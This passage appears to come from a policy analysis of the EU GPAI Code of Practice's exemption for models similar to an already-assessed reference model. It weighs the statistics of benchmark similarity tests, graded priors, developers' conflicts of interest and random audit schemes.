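These provisions were unchanged in August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could write the exemptions into its own policy. No developer appears to have announced that it relies on the exemptions, but outsiders might not find out if one does rely on them,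 because developers send the justification to the AI Office and the status removes their duty to publish a summary.

### A yes-or-no test and a graded prior

The Code's benchmark condition is hard to apply to models that are alike. Suppose a developer compares two equally capable models on five benchmarks, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, about the same as CAISI's on GPQA Diamond. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the new model will score higher on at least one benchmark, and so fail the condition, 97% of the time by chance. If the developer ignores differences of up to 5.6 points, the new model will pass 89% of the time, but a model that is truly 2.8 points better on every benchmark will also pass 42% of the time.

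A graded prior would help here. If the two models get the same score on one benchmark, the developer can be 95% sure only that the new one is less than 4.6 points better. Suppose an expert who knows how the developer made both versions expects their true scores to differ by about 1 point (one standard deviation). Combining this judgement with the test result lowers the bound from 4.6 points to about 1.5. The developer could get the same precision from a benchmark almost nine times as long, which may be cheaper than finding a reliable expert.

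The Code also compares the new model with its reference, whereas the exceedance calculation compares it with a limit. If A's rate were 18% instead of 10%, the same σ_δ of 0.45 would give B a 39% chance of exceeding 20%. The models would be just as similar, but skipping B's test would be far riskier. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin when the developer judges the reference model's risk acceptable, but it doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

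Small differences can also accumulate over a series of models. The Code doesn't make clear whether a model that was excused from part of the assessment can become the reference for the next one. If it can, and each step has an independent σ_δ of 0.2, the difference between the tenth model and the original reference has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63. That is just above the 0.61 at which the evaluator in the example would want to test B.

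With a graded prior, a regulator could match the amount of testing to the risk. A model with a 1% chance of exceeding the limit might need only the light benchmarks, while a model with a 5% chance might need a short external test and one with a 19% chance might need the full evaluation. But this depends on a number that experts may not be able to supply reliably, whereas the Code requires only a reasoned justification.

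### The case for relief

Thorough evaluation takes time and qualified people, who are scarce. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, and evaluators should have expertise such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience. The Code also covers developers who search for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one. If evaluators spend a month on a near-copy of a model they have already examined, they have less time for a new kind of model.

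Developers also release many versions of the same model. Commission guidelines that METR cites treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as a single model, so a new fine-tuned version doesn't automatically count as a new model. The Code's similarity rule, however, compares individual versions. Repeating every external evaluation for each version would add little if the developer had changed only the tone of the answers.

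The rule also allows a reference from before July 2025 only for a model that is no more capable than that reference, apart from immaterial increases. The Code's lead drafters named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus among the most advanced models of that time, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. A new frontier model would therefore need a recent reference that has been through the full assessment.

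### The case against

The benchmark condition covers only capabilities. A version with the same capabilities but weaker safeguards would pass it, and the third condition would exclude that version only if the developer knew about the weakness or had other grounds for suspicion. Models with similar capabilities can differ greatly in how readily they comply with harmful requests. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study published by the Commission's research centre, proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability triggers when assessing systemic risk. Adding a safety benchmark to the similarity conditions would take very little extra work.

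It is also unclear how large a change has to be before an earlier assessment stops applying. In another study for the Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues describe how hard it is to set a threshold at which an altered model behaves like a new one. They recommend experiments to test whether measures of the alteration, such as the amount of fine-tuning, predict changes in behaviour.

Developers also have a conflict of interest, since a finding of similarity saves them money and time. Even an honest developer may test too little if other people would bear most of the harm. In the earlier example, a developer who would bear only a fifth of the $100,000 loss would test B only if its chance of exceeding the limit were above 50%. B's central estimate is below the limit, so that chance can't reach 50% however large σ_δ is, and this developer would never pay for the test.

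The Code tries to limit such conflicts within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for dividing responsibility for risk. One way to comply is to have risk monitored by an executive who isn't responsible for research or products. But that executive still works for the developer, and the Code's definition of an independent evaluator rules out financial dependence on the developer. Similarity status removes the requirement for independent evaluation, so the people best placed to discover a false claim of similarity may never examine the model.

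This rule requires a written justification, but the public doesn't see it. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers don't have to disclose their judgements about safety as decisions, which is too broad a claim for this rule. The AI Office may also find the justification hard to check. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that developers use different methods and baselines for biological risk, so their results are hard to compare.

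OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a more cautious approach to uncertainty. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. Applying the same approach to similarity would mean denying the exemption whenever a material increase in risk remained plausible.

A regulator could also keep the exemption and check a random sample of the models that receive it. Developers would state a range for the result they expect from each evaluation they skip, and outsiders would then run some of those evaluations. Counting only the models over the limit would expose bad judgement slowly. Ten checks would find at least one model over the limit about 40% of the time if each model had a 5% chance of exceeding it, and 88% of the time if the chance were 19%. Comparing every result with the developer's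 range would reveal overconfidence sooner, because a result can fall outside the range without exceeding the limit. The Code doesn't provide for such a scheme, but the AI Office already has the power to run its own evaluations.
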